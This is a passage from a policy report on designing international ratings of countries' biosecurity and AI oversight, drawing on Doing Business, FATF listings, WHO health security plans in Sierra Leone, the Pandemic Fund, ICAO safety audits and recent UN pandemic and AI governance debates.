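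Leaders sometimes said openly that they were making reforms to raise their country's rank. Indonesia's land minister said the government had issued a regulation to respond to the World Bank's survey. Georgia set out to rise from 100th into the top 20 in two years, and critics accused it of gaming the system. Some of these reforms may still have been good, since a faster company register is useful even if the government built it for the ranking.

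A government could game a biological and AI rating by passing a law on dual-use research but never inspecting a laboratory, running a tabletop exercise designed to go well, or opening an AI incident channel that nobody uses. It could also misreport data, which is already a concern in health self-assessments.

The Financial Action Task Force grades countries separately on their rules and their results. This is a sensible defence against giving full credit for laws that achieve little, and a risk rating could do the same. A government that had only passed a law would still get some credit, but readers could see that the results were missing.

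### How Doing Business ended

The World Bank suspended Doing Business in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities in the data. An internal review found improper changes affecting China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how the changes had happened.

WilmerHale's report, published in September 2021, found that China, ranked 78th in the 2018 edition, would have ranked 85th without the changes. At the time of the changes, the Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital and wanted China's support. The investigators concluded that staff had altered the data under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva, who by 2021 led the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing, and the Fund's board found the evidence against her inconclusive.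 The Bank ended Doing Business the day the report came out.

China's rank changed by only seven places, but the change destroyed confidence in a ranking of 190 countries. It also affected other publications that used Doing Business data. The World Bank lists three well-known indexes that did so, including one from the World Economic Forum.

The people who collected the data worked for the Bank, which needed something from a country they were rating and also advised governments on how to improve their scores. A new rating body should keep scoring separate from fundraising and advice. It should also publish every late change to a score, with the reason and who approved it, so that outsiders can at least see that a score moved just before publication.

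The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores the rules, the public services that support them, and how easily companies can operate in practice. It draws on both experts and surveys of companies. The Bank publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculations, and it doesn't give countries an overall rank.

Dropping the rank reduces the reward for cheating, but probably also the pressure to reform. In 2005, World Bank staff defended a single rank because politicians and journalists easily understand it, and compared it to keeping score in sport. Publishing only a range of ranks would be best for a biological and AI rating, but it would lose some of this simplicity. The trafficking grades and the FATF's lists draw a clear line without ranking countries from first to last, and a few published minimums could do the same.

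### Harm to poor countries

The financial damage that Lagarda and Verastegui found was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, which depend more on a few foreign banks. Listing can also do political damage. Just Security's *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic* describes research by an advocacy group, the Civic Advisory Hub, in eight African countries. Governments rushed through new laws, and banks froze or closed charities' accounts. In Cameroon, the World Bank paid out only 8% of the money for one major programme because of extra checks and banking problems.

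Some governments used the FATF's standards as cover for repression. Pressure on charities in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria continued after each country had left the grey list, even though risk assessments in countries such as Nigeria found that most charities posed little risk. These cases come from the Civic Advisory Hub, which campaigns on these issues. They show that a government can use an international standard as an excuse to do what it already wanted to do, but not how common such abuses are.

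In 2024 the FATF changed its listing criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors. It also gave the least developed countries more time to make reforms.

A low biological score could do similar harm if it led foreign partners to stop sending reagents or samples to a country's laboratories, which would make outbreaks harder to detect. A government could also use a low AI score to justify controls on journalists or political speech. The rating body should therefore ask for specific measures, such as an inventory of dangerous pathogens, and avoid calling a whole country "high risk". It should also give no credit for laws that go far beyond the danger they address.

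### Who would punish a low score

Banks have a direct reason to act on the FATF's lists, because regulators can fine them for handling criminal money. Few organisations face a comparable penalty for dealing with a country that has weak laboratory security or no AI regulator. Investors lose money almost everywhere in a pandemic, so moving their investments out of a badly governed country protects them very little.

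Some groups could still respond:

| Who | Possible response | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research funders | Refuse to pay for dangerous experiments in countries without oversight | Strong where laboratories depend on foreign grants |
| DNA suppliers | Check customers in low-scoring countries more closely | Moderate |
| Foreign regulators and public buyers | Require outside tests of AI systems from low-scoring countries | Potentially strong for countries that export AI |
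| Insurers and lenders | Charge more | Weak while there are few data on losses |
| Officials and professional peers | Press for reform from inside government | Moderate, but available everywhere |

Ratings could most immediately affect research funding. In May 2025 a US executive order stopped federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread) in countries without adequate oversight. A published rating could help funders decide what counts as adequate. They should limit any penalty to the dangerous research, because cutting off money for disease surveillance would make everyone less safe.

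For AI, access to foreign markets is probably the strongest incentive. If several large economies required extra testing for models from countries with weak oversight, developers would have a reason to want better rules at home. Governments are unlikely to base such a requirement on a new, untested rating, so this pressure would take years to develop.

### The United States and China

Low scores would matter most in the US and China, where companies build most frontier AI, but they are also the hardest countries to pressure. Neither depends on aid, and investors are unlikely to avoid either because of a poor score for AI oversight. Ratings backed by American power, such as the human trafficking grades, also put less pressure on the US itself.

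Powerful countries can put pressure on the rater instead of changing their policies. China led an effort to remove the rankings from the World Bank's Doing Business report, and the report's data scandal shows that an organisation may manipulate its data to please a country whose support it needs. A government can also promote a rating that favours it. Chinese research institutes already publish AI governance indices. Journalists who see several conflicting scores may ignore them all.

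China also responded to Doing Business more constructively, by reforming building permits and other procedures, and its published rank rose to 31st in the 2020 edition. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, set a target of reaching the top 20 by 2018. Large countries care about their standing, at least when the reforms suit their leaders' economic plans. It is much less clear that either the US or China would accept slower AI development for a better score.

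High scores can also cause problems, because governments can use them to reassure the public. In February 2020, President Donald Trump held up a chart from the GHS Index at a White House briefing to show that the US was the country best prepared for an epidemic. A low score on one of the published minimums would have been harder to use this way, which is another reason to print the minimums beside the overall result.

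Rivalry between the United States and China might have more effect than shame. In an experiment by Doshi and colleagues, Indians who learned that China ranked highly on Doing Business considered it more important to improve India's rank. A rating body could use this kind of rivalry by printing the American and Chinese results for frontier AI side by side. If one country tested models before release and the other didn't, politicians in the second would have to explain why. They might answer that lighter rules help their country win the AI race, so the comparison would work best on measures that take developers little time, such as reporting incidents and protecting models from theft.

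## From a low score to an action plan and the money for it

A government that wants a better score has to work out what to do first and how to pay for it. Health security has an established route from an assessment to a costed plan, but most plans stall for lack of money. AI governance has many assessments but very few costed plans and very little funding to carry them out.

### The route from assessment to plan

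In health security, the route has four steps:

1. A Joint External Evaluation (JEE) identifies weak capacities and recommends improvements.
2. Officials look up the weak capacities in WHO's benchmarks, a catalogue of actions sorted by the level they help a country reach. A country at level 2 on laboratory safety looks up the actions for level 3.
3. The government chooses priorities, estimates their cost and writes them into a National Action Plan for Health Security, which usually covers five years.
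4. The treasury and foreign donors decide which parts to pay for.

According to WHO's *National Action Plan for Health Security*, 98 countries have written at least one plan, for a total of 127 five-year plans and 50 shorter operational ones. In April 2026, WHO listed five of the five-year plans as still running and about 46 as out of date. It listed the period of the rest as unknown, so the number still running is probably well above five.

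Far fewer countries publish what their plans cost. Weets, Eaneff and Katz (2024), in *An incomplete picture*, found itemised costs for only nine of the 82 countries that had a plan in September 2023. Some published plans list a cost of zero for things that obviously cost money, such as buying yellow fever vaccine. Other governments have estimated their costs without publishing the details. *Spatial and temporal distribution of infectious disease epidemics* draws on 30 costed African plans, with costs ranging from about $7 million for Eswatini to $700 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

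These counts don't show how many plans are fully funded, but the total cost is far more than the money set aside for it. Eaneff, Graeden and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Investing in global health security* that bringing every country up to level 4 would cost $124 billion over five years.

### Sierra Leone's two plans

Sierra Leone has twice gone through the whole process from score to action plan to funding, and its officials have published unusually frank accounts of it. The country suffered badly in the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 and volunteered early for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE).

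| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| JEE it was based on | 2016 | 2023 |
| Period | 2018–2022, extended to 2024 | 2025–2029 |
| Main activities | 166 | 257 |
| Estimated cost | $291 million | $91.6 million |
| Share of cost with money behind it | 37% | About 21% at the start |

*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials chose a smaller set of activities each year during the first plan. They compared each current score with the requirements for the next level and looked for actions that would close the gap, first in the previous year's unfinished work, then in the five-year plan, and then in WHO's benchmarks. They chose three or four activities per subject, 52 in all for 2019. Officials could use an annual rating directly in a process like this.

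Funding was the plan's weak point. There was no central fund, so the official in charge of each subject had to find donors for it. Subjects that few donors cared about, such as chemical and radiation emergencies, fell behind. Donors and ministries also tended to pay for the cheaper activities. Fofanah reports in *Evaluating the implementation of Sierra Leone’s first National Action Plan* that the average funded activity cost about $1 million and the average unfunded one about $4 million.

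*Designing a focused and impact-oriented second strategic National Action Plan* (Caulker, Jalloh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the government tried to improve on its first plan. WHO's software turned the 2023 JEE scores into a draft with about 900 generic actions. In workshops, officials cut these to 257, keeping only actions that should raise a JEE score or meet an urgent national need. They aimed to raise every capacity at level 1 or 2 by two levels by 2029, which is very ambitious given how the first plan turned out.

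Officials finished the new plan in April 2025, more than two years after the experts visited in early 2023. WHO published the experts' report in November 2023, but the government didn't learn of its publication until March 2024. A delay of more than two years is too long for a yearly rating, so governments should be able to start planning from draft results.

Writing the plan cost only $75,000, and some parts of it would also be cheap to carry out. Cooperation between health and security authorities makes up 0.3% of the budget, or roughly $275,000 over five years, which a single donor could pay for.

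### Whether the first plan raised scores

Sierra Leone's scores give a mixed answer.

| Measure | Start | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own SPAR score | 38% (2018) | 55% (2024) |
| JEE indicators at level 1 or 2 | 61% (2016) | 62% (2023) |
| JEE indicators at level 4 | 17% (2016) | 11% (2023) |

The government saw steady progress, but outside experts saw almost none. WHO changed both questionnaires in the meantime, so neither trend is easy to interpret. The JEE grew from 48 indicators to 56 between the two visits, and some of its standards became stricter.

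Fofanah gives the plan an overall implementation rate of 65%, but this is an average across the smaller tasks within each activity. Only 39 of the 166 activities were complete by 2024, and 22 had never started. Laboratory safety and security had one of the lowest rates, at 29%.

Finishing activities also didn't reliably raise scores. Officials completed 85% of the work on communicating with the public, yet the SPAR score for that subject fell from 87% to 73% between 2021 and 2024. Food safety was the only subject where completion didn't improve, and its score went up by 20 points. Caulker and colleagues plausibly blame badly chosen activities, but COVID-19 also disrupted the plan. These evaluations were written mostly by WHO and Sierra Leonean government staff, who had little reason to make the results look worse than they were.

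After seven years and at least $108 million in commitments, visiting experts could detect little improvement, though one country's experience can't show what would have happened without a plan. Donors should expect slow results and be suspicious of plans that promise quick ones.

### How the Pandemic Fund uses scores

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, is the main international fund for this work in low- and middle-income countries. By March 2026, it had awarded $1.4 billion in grants to 67 projects covering 128 countries, with nearly half going to sub-Saharan Africa (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Its donors have pledged almost $3 billion.

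In its second round, the Pandemic Fund asked applicants to name the JEE indicators a project would improve, with level 4 or 5 as the goal. Reviewers then score the application itself. The Fund's *Scoring and Weighting Methodology* (2025) allocated a quarter of the third-round marks to the country's needs and how well the project matched its national priorities, and another quarter to the project's aims and activities. A proposal needed at least 80% overall and in each section.

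This system favours governments that can write good applications. In the first three rounds, countries requested more than six times the money available, and some very needy ones never won a grant of their own. The Pandemic Fund changed its approach in April 2026. Its *Call for Proposals* for the fourth round is open to only 15 countries, chosen for their large gaps, high risks and difficult circumstances. They share up to $244 million and can apply at any time over a year. The 80% threshold still applies, so a weak application can delay the money.

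The Fund is less informative about results. Its March 2026 summary lists 353 new or improved laboratories and almost 90,000 trained community health workers, but no changes in JEE or SPAR scores. Just under half of the countries in the first two rounds said their projects addressed gaps in their national plans. The most promising figure is a sixfold rise in use of the 7-1-7 target among 26 countries, because the target concerns how fast they respond, although a country can adopt it without meeting it.

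It is also hard to tell how much money has reached projects. The Pandemic Fund's 2026 summaries give the amount awarded but not the amount paid out. According to the summaries, the grants unlocked another $10.1 billion, with $4 billion from the countries' own budgets and the rest from international lenders and donors. The Fund reports that by mid-2025, projects in the first two rounds had received 45% of the promised international money and 21.5% of the promised domestic money.

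Sierra Leone's grant shows why the larger totals should be read with care. The Pandemic Fund awarded the country $20.1 million for surveillance, laboratories and staff, and lists a further $50.6 million from other sources. Together these equal more than three-quarters of the cost of the second national plan, yet officials could identify money for only about a fifth of it. Some of the $50.6 million may be in kind or pay for work outside the plan.

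### Plans that depend on aid

Aid is falling, and plans like Sierra Leone's have few other sources of money. A freeze on US funding in early 2025 delayed the workshop to approve the plan, and officials had to look for other sponsors. 68% of the 639 tasks scheduled for the first two years had no funding. *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports a $5.36 billion funding gap at the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and is a partner in Sierra Leone's Pandemic Fund project.

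Emergency response draws on the same money as preparedness. In June 2026 the Pandemic Fund's board released up to $220.6 million for an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa, nearly as much as its whole fourth funding round, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). The decision was surely right, but preparedness budgets will keep shrinking if every large outbreak is funded from them.

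Funding cuts can damage the scores as well as the work. WHO paid for most of Sierra Leone's yearly self-assessments and quarterly progress meetings during the first plan. Without that support, a government might stop collecting the evidence used to rate it, and its score could fall for that reason alone.

Donors may also prefer to set their own targets. A framework between the U.S. Government and Government of Sierra Leone (2026) adopts the 7-1-7 timetable as a goal for 2030 and adds that Sierra Leone should notify the U.S. within a day of detecting an outbreak. The framework fits the national plan fairly well, but a ministry with five donors could have to report on five sets of goals.

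Governments can limit the damage from losing donor money by identifying a small core of each plan that the treasury will fund regardless of what donors do. This core should include laws, inspectors' salaries and the yearly review. Donors are better suited to paying for one-off purchases such as laboratory equipment.

### What AI has instead

AI has no agreed list of actions like WHO's benchmarks, and no fund like the Pandemic Fund. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, is probably the closest AI equivalent of a JEE. It examines a country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure, and produces a report with recommendations instead of a score. It is based on UNESCO's ethical principles, so it covers bias and inclusion more thoroughly than emergencies.

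Some governments have acted after an assessment. Chile was the first country to complete one, and in May 2024 it presented an updated national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its congress. UNESCO described both as following its recommendations. But Chile had already adopted an AI policy in 2021, so it was already willing to act, and other countries may do much less.

The World Internet Conference (WIC) proposes using readiness results to set priorities for building capacity in phases. It suggests cheap public tools, training materials in local languages, regional courses and long-term technical support. Sensibly, it would judge success by whether people keep using and maintaining the tools. It doesn't say who would pay for this.

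Several other efforts exist, with very different amounts of money behind them.

| Effort | Money | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund, for comparison | $1.4 billion awarded | Surveillance, laboratories, health workers |
| UNESCO's assessments | Small project budgets | Assessment and advice |
| National AI safety institutes | Their own governments' budgets | Testing tools and joint exercises |
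| UN fund for AI, proposed in February 2026 | A target of $3 billion | Skills, data and computing power |
| WIC's priorities | No source named | Tools, training and technical support |

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024, but it didn't include a budget. The fund that Secretary-General António Guterres later proposed is mainly meant to help poorer countries use AI, so it could reach its full target and still not pay for any incident reporting offices.

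AI safety institutes offer the most relevant practical help. The UK's institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Kenya has taken part in joint tests with institutes from richer countries. This helps governments that already have a few specialists, but a country with none would first need funding for a specialist's salary.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lower-middle-income country gets its first rating. It has no AI incident reporting. Six of its 40 public laboratories hold especially dangerous pathogens, but no ministry knows which six. The rating body stops collecting evidence on 31 October each year.

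| Gap | Action | Owner | Cost | Deadline | Evidence for a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI incident channel | Open an online form and hotline with two staff | National cybersecurity team | $150,000 a year | 31 March | Public contact details, and a prompt reply to an unannounced test |
| No duty to report AI incidents | Issue a regulation that covers near misses and sharing between agencies | Digital ministry | $50,000 | 30 September | Official text, in force |
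| No record of dangerous pathogens | Survey all 40 laboratories | Health ministry, with agriculture | $120,000 | 30 April | Dated public notice that the record exists, which reviewers check on site |
| No staff vetting | Add background checks to laboratory licences | Biosafety agency | $30,000 | 31 July | Published licence conditions |
| Poor security at six laboratories | Install locks, alarms and freezer logs, and train staff | Laboratory directors | $900,000 | 31 October of the following year | Confidential inspection report for each site |

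The survey has to come first, because the government doesn't yet know where to put the locks. Each action has one owner, so the president's office knows whom to call when a deadline passes.

WIC's assessment breaks incident reporting into six yes-or-no facts. This programme would give the country four in the first year: a channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses, and rules for passing reports to other agencies. The other two depend on how officials handle real incidents, so the country cannot schedule them. The country would also meet one of the suggested minimums for biological risks, a current record of its dangerous pathogens.

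The first four actions cost $350,000 and would produce all of next year's score gains. The laboratory upgrades cost $900,000 and probably reduce the danger most, but they would not raise the score until the year after. A minister who cares only about the score would postpone them. The rating body could discourage this by showing large projects as "under way and on schedule" on the country's page, without awarding points early.

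The government should also check whether it already has documents it could publish, since putting them online costs almost nothing. The GHS Index's *Sierra Leone* notes that the 2023 JEE mentions a plan for tracking drug resistance, but the researchers couldn't find the plan.

A health security donor might pay for the laboratory work. The treasury would probably have to pay for the AI work, and most governments can afford $200,000 in the first year.

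### How money should follow scores

If donors give most to countries with low scores, a government can lose money by improving. If a fund paid $1 million for every point below 100, a country that scored 30 would receive $70 million, and raising its score to 40 would cut its next grant to $60 million. Few health ministers would deliberately leave laboratories unsafe to keep the money, but they might score their own countries harshly, as Cheng and colleagues say some governments already do before an outside review.

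Paying for improvement creates the opposite problem, because the countries that most need help can get the least money. At $1 million per point gained, a country with a capable civil service might gain 12 points and receive $12 million, while one with a handful of trained officials might gain 3 points and receive $3 million.

Donors could also pay countries for being assessed. After the Ebola epidemic, one international commission proposed that the World Bank and other donors fund health systems only in countries that accept outside assessment, according to *Toward a Common Secure Future*. This encourages honesty, because a bad result doesn't reduce a country's funding. But it doesn't encourage anyone to fix the problems, and patients could suffer because their government refused to be assessed.

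A combination would work better. A fund could set each country's total at the start of a plan, based on population, income, exposure to outbreaks and an outside assessment. Governments can't easily manipulate the first three. The country would keep that total for the whole plan even if its score rose, and later grants would shrink gradually. The fund would pay perhaps half at the start and the rest as the country completed agreed actions. The Pandemic Fund's fourth round already does part of this by setting amounts in advance for countries chosen by need. It could also pay for applications, which should be affordable if a whole national plan costs $75,000 to write.

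Payments shouldn't depend directly on the score. Sierra Leone's self-assessed score for its human health capacities fell from 57% to 51% in 2021, when WHO introduced a stricter questionnaire. A fund that based payments on the score would have cut the country's money because the questionnaire had changed.

Actions are a safer basis for payment, but Sierra Leone completed many of them without a matching rise in its scores. The last payment should therefore require a demonstration, such as an exercise, an inspection, or an outbreak that the country detected and reported on time. If a country fails for lack of trained people, the fund should send help and extend the deadline. If the government hasn't issued a regulation that would cost it almost nothing, the fund can reasonably hold the money back until it does.

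## Which body could issue the ratings

Governments hold most of the evidence that a yearly rating needs, but the publisher can't depend on their goodwill. Existing monitors follow four designs, each with a serious weakness.

| Design and example | Mandate | Access | Independence | Relative cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty secretariat that collects state reports (WHO) | Strong: states must report | What governments send, plus visits by invitation | Low, because member states control it | Low | Every year |
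| Agency that audits states (International Civil Aviation Organization) | Strong: states sign an audit agreement | Documents, officials and site visits | Moderate | High | Often many years between audits |
| Independent board (Global Preparedness Monitoring Board) | Weak | Mostly other organisations' data | Fairly high, but WHO hosts it | Low | Every year, for the world as a whole |
| Non-governmental index (NTI Nuclear Security Index) | None | Public sources and governments' comments | High towards governments, lower towards donors | Moderate | Every two or three years |

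### How civil aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that has audited governments' oversight of aviation safety since 1999. Its auditors check whether the national regulator inspects airlines properly, instead of inspecting the airlines directly. An AI rating should similarly check whether a government would notice a careless developer.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* covers the years 2022 to 2024. An audit works roughly like this:

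1. ICAO chooses countries by their earlier results, their air traffic and their progress on known problems. It publishes a provisional schedule in June for the following year.
2. The government answers the audit questions about itself online, a step that ICAO's *USOAP Continuous Monitoring Approach (CMA) Workshop* (2024) teaches officials to carry out.
3. A team visits. In Ethiopia, auditors started on 14 October 2026 and planned to finish by 27 October, according to Thome (2026), in *CAO Audit Mission launches USOAP-CMA in Ethiopia*.
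4. The auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. If they can't get enough evidence, they mark it not satisfactory.
5. The government files a plan to correct the problems. ICAO can check a new law from its headquarters, but it has to visit again to check whether inspections take place.

The audits in this period used 790 questions, and the score is a simple percentage:

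score = 100 × satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions

A country with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 applicable questions would score 70%. Because every question counts equally, a country could score well overall while failing on the questions that most affect operational safety, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for these priority questions.

ICAO groups the questions into eight "critical elements". It compared the 2014 and 2024 averages for 159 of its 193 member states.

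| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
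| Fixing safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points for the first five elements, which a government sets up, but by only 3.7 for the last three, which its regulator then has to carry out. In Western and Central Africa, countries averaged 83 for aviation law in 2024 but 36 for fixing safety problems. If a gap like this remains after 25 years of audits with site visits, a new rating of biology and AI will probably show one too.

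It's hard to say how much the audits have improved oversight. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits and found an average gain of 4.9 points, which it takes as a sign that its audits help. But while the score rose in 50 of the pairs, by an average of 20.8 points, it fell in the other 39, by an average of 15.3. Swings this large may partly reflect changes in the questions or the auditors. Fatal accidents have also declined since 1999, but aircraft technology improved over the same years, and so many countries joined the programme that there is no good comparison group.

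Even ICAO's average is uncertain. The results report puts it at 68.67% for the end of 2024, but a paper for the agency's assembly, ICAO (2025), gives 67.71% for the same date. The difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace of the past decade.

### Why governments cooperate with ICAO

Each audited state signs an agreement with ICAO and must answer its requests for information. If a government ignores a request or answers it badly, ICAO can record that as a failing. The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a government has let someone operate without meeting minimum standards, creating an immediate risk. ICAO then gives the technical details to every member state. After ICAO found such a concern in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines.

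At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Anyone can also compare countries' scores through *Safety Audit Results* on ICAO's website.

ICAO is more discreet about security, meaning protection against attacks. It runs separate security audits and posts serious concerns on a restricted site. In an assembly paper, it reported that 24 security concerns in 11 countries were unresolved at the end of 2024, but it didn't name the countries. ICAO's approach is a useful precedent for laboratory security because it shows that one agency can publish some weaknesses and keep others from attackers.

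However, the audits are slow. ICAO's map of its work from 2022 to 2024 shows 36 audits, not counting six narrower ones. At 12 a year, auditing all 193 members once would take about 16 years. Governments also asked to postpone about 30% of security audits in those three years, often too late for ICAO to prepare a visit to another country instead.

The programme depends increasingly on voluntary funding and on experts lent by governments, including long-term staff from the United States, China, France and Singapore. Borrowing staff keeps costs down and gives powerful countries a stake in the audits, but a government that lends staff may also hope for lenient treatment.

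ICAO's audits would be hard to copy for biological and AI risks. Governments have good reason to let ICAO's auditors in because they want their airlines to be able to land abroad. No country currently loses access to anything comparable by refusing to open its pathogen laboratories or AI regulator to inspection.

### A board without an audience and an index without a mandate

WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) in 2018 to assess how ready the world is for health emergencies. Its members are political leaders, heads of agencies and experts. Its framework has 90 indicators covering risk, preparedness and impact, according to GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). It tracks global progress and doesn't grade individual countries.

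The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) warned in 2019 that the world was vulnerable to a new pandemic. The Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) credits it for that warning, but finds that it had too little money and operated from within WHO. It also had no mandate to report to the World Health Assembly, the World Bank's governing bodies or the United Nations, so none of them was obliged to consider its warnings.

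The NTI Nuclear Security Index has no official mandate. It scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material from theft and nuclear facilities from sabotage. It first appeared in 2012, and its latest edition appeared in 2026. The researchers use laws, regulations, treaty membership and other public evidence, and don't inspect sites. Governments can comment on the data before publication.

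Nuclear security is at least as secretive as biosecurity, so the index shows that outsiders can rate a sensitive subject without access to secret information. It can establish whether a country requires armed guards, but not whether they are effective. It also rates countries with weapons-usable material separately from those without it, and an AI rating could similarly have a separate section for frontier developers.

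Governments cannot veto such an index, but its funding is not guaranteed. NTI's GHS Index, for instance, has had no worldwide edition since 2021.

### The 2026 debate on pandemic monitoring

The GPMB's mandate ends in 2026, and in May the GPMB and the Independent Panel each proposed what should come next. The Panel's co-chairs are Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia.

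The GPMB wants a permanent, independent mechanism to track pandemic risk. The Panel asked political leaders to endorse a unified mechanism for monitoring outbreaks and pandemics, with work divided among three levels:

- National bodies would test their own systems with exercises and connect the findings to budgets.
- Regional bodies would organise reviews by neighbouring countries and help to fix the gaps.
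- A global body would assess worldwide risk, financing, and the readiness of institutions such as WHO and the Pandemic Fund.

The Panel also wants a transitional global body after the GPMB closes. It would have secure funding and report to the World Health Assembly, the UN General Assembly and the World Bank's governing bodies.

Neither proposal includes a yearly published score for every country. The Panel wants shared responsibility instead of external judgement, and one academic it interviewed thought a head of state would be more likely to listen to a regional peer than to a global body. That is plausible, but neighbours also have reasons to be lenient with each other. Regional reviews would be more credible if each team included people from another region.

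The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) reports a survey of specialists, who favoured, by 41 to 5, a mechanism to consolidate monitoring of readiness. For a separate body to assess pandemic risk, 58% preferred a fully independent secretariat and 42% a multilateral one such as WHO. 80% wanted that body to report faster, even if its reports were less comprehensive, which supports a light yearly update. But only 35 to 45 people gave meaningful answers, most of them in North America and Europe. The organisers also reached them through their own channels, so the support may be inflated.

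### What the UN declaration did

Governments planned to adopt a political declaration on pandemics by consensus at a UN meeting on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected. The US delegate complained of "divisive ideologies" and of references to unfinished talks on sharing pathogens (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*).

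The General Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

The negotiators' draft of 28 July created no monitoring body (United Nations, 2026). In it, governments committed to strengthening "objective, science- and evidence-based monitoring, driven by country priorities". They would also review existing assessments under WHO's leadership and merge some where appropriate, partly to reduce the reporting burden.

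Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting* describes most later changes to the draft as minor, except for a welcome move to review progress earlier. That review will now take place in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028, two years sooner than in the draft. According to allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration But Say* (2026), campaigners who had pushed for the declaration welcomed its adoption but found few measurable or time-bound commitments in it.

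The declaration did not create a new institution for either of the May proposals. The commitment to merge assessments could still help a rating body that reuses WHO's data, but it could hurt one that sends governments another long questionnaire.

### What health and weapons treaties allow

The amended International Health Regulations (IHR) came into force in September 2025 and created a committee of states to support their implementation. The committee may advise and assist countries, but the regulations bar it from a punitive role. The Independent Panel hopes the committee will develop better measures of how health systems perform in practice. The committee could improve the questions in WHO's self-assessments, but it can't give a country a failing rating.

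The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025, is much further from producing any monitoring. Countries can't sign it until they finish the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, which the assembly will take up again in May 2027. The agreement provides for a mechanism to help countries carry it out, but the Panel expects the agreement's governing conference to set this up only six years after the agreement enters into force, which means 2033 at the earliest. One respondent to the Panel's survey pointed out that negotiators had dropped an independent monitoring mechanism from the draft.

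The Biological Weapons Convention has the largest gap, because it bans biological weapons but has no body to verify compliance. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A small support unit in Geneva collects countries' yearly declarations, but it has no authority to judge whether they are true.

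A rating couldn't fill this gap. Laboratory inspectors might notice poor record-keeping, but a government with a secret weapons programme would not show it to them. The rating body should say plainly that a high biosecurity score does not mean a country has no biological weapons.

### AI bodies and their mandates

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who summarise the evidence on AI's effects and risks. Governments asked it to inform policy without prescribing it, so it could report that few countries require incident reporting but couldn't grade individual countries. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy, and it has no inspectors.

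In late 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Such a framework could include a mandate to review countries, and is probably the best current opportunity to create one. But a year is very short, given that governments couldn't reach consensus on a non-binding declaration about pandemics, a subject they have negotiated for decades.

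The OECD has the most relevant experience. Besides publishing its AI index, it has long used peer review in other fields. In its reviews of foreign bribery laws, experts from two other member countries lead each evaluation, and the government under review can't block the report. The OECD could use the same method for AI oversight, but China and most other countries aren't members.

The international network of AI safety institutes started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The institutes know far more about frontier AI than most diplomats do, so they could lend experts for country reviews. But they shouldn't issue the ratings themselves, because each institute would be helping to judge the government that funds it.

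*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, makes the most ambitious proposal, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforces them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The plan's models include ICAO and the anti-money-laundering body FATF.

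Certification would give governments an incentive to meet the standards, which other AI bodies lack, because governments that failed would lose trade. But customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban, because a car part designed with AI looks like any other. The plan also needs large markets to join. If the United States failed the standards, few countries would cut themselves off from American AI and everything made with it.

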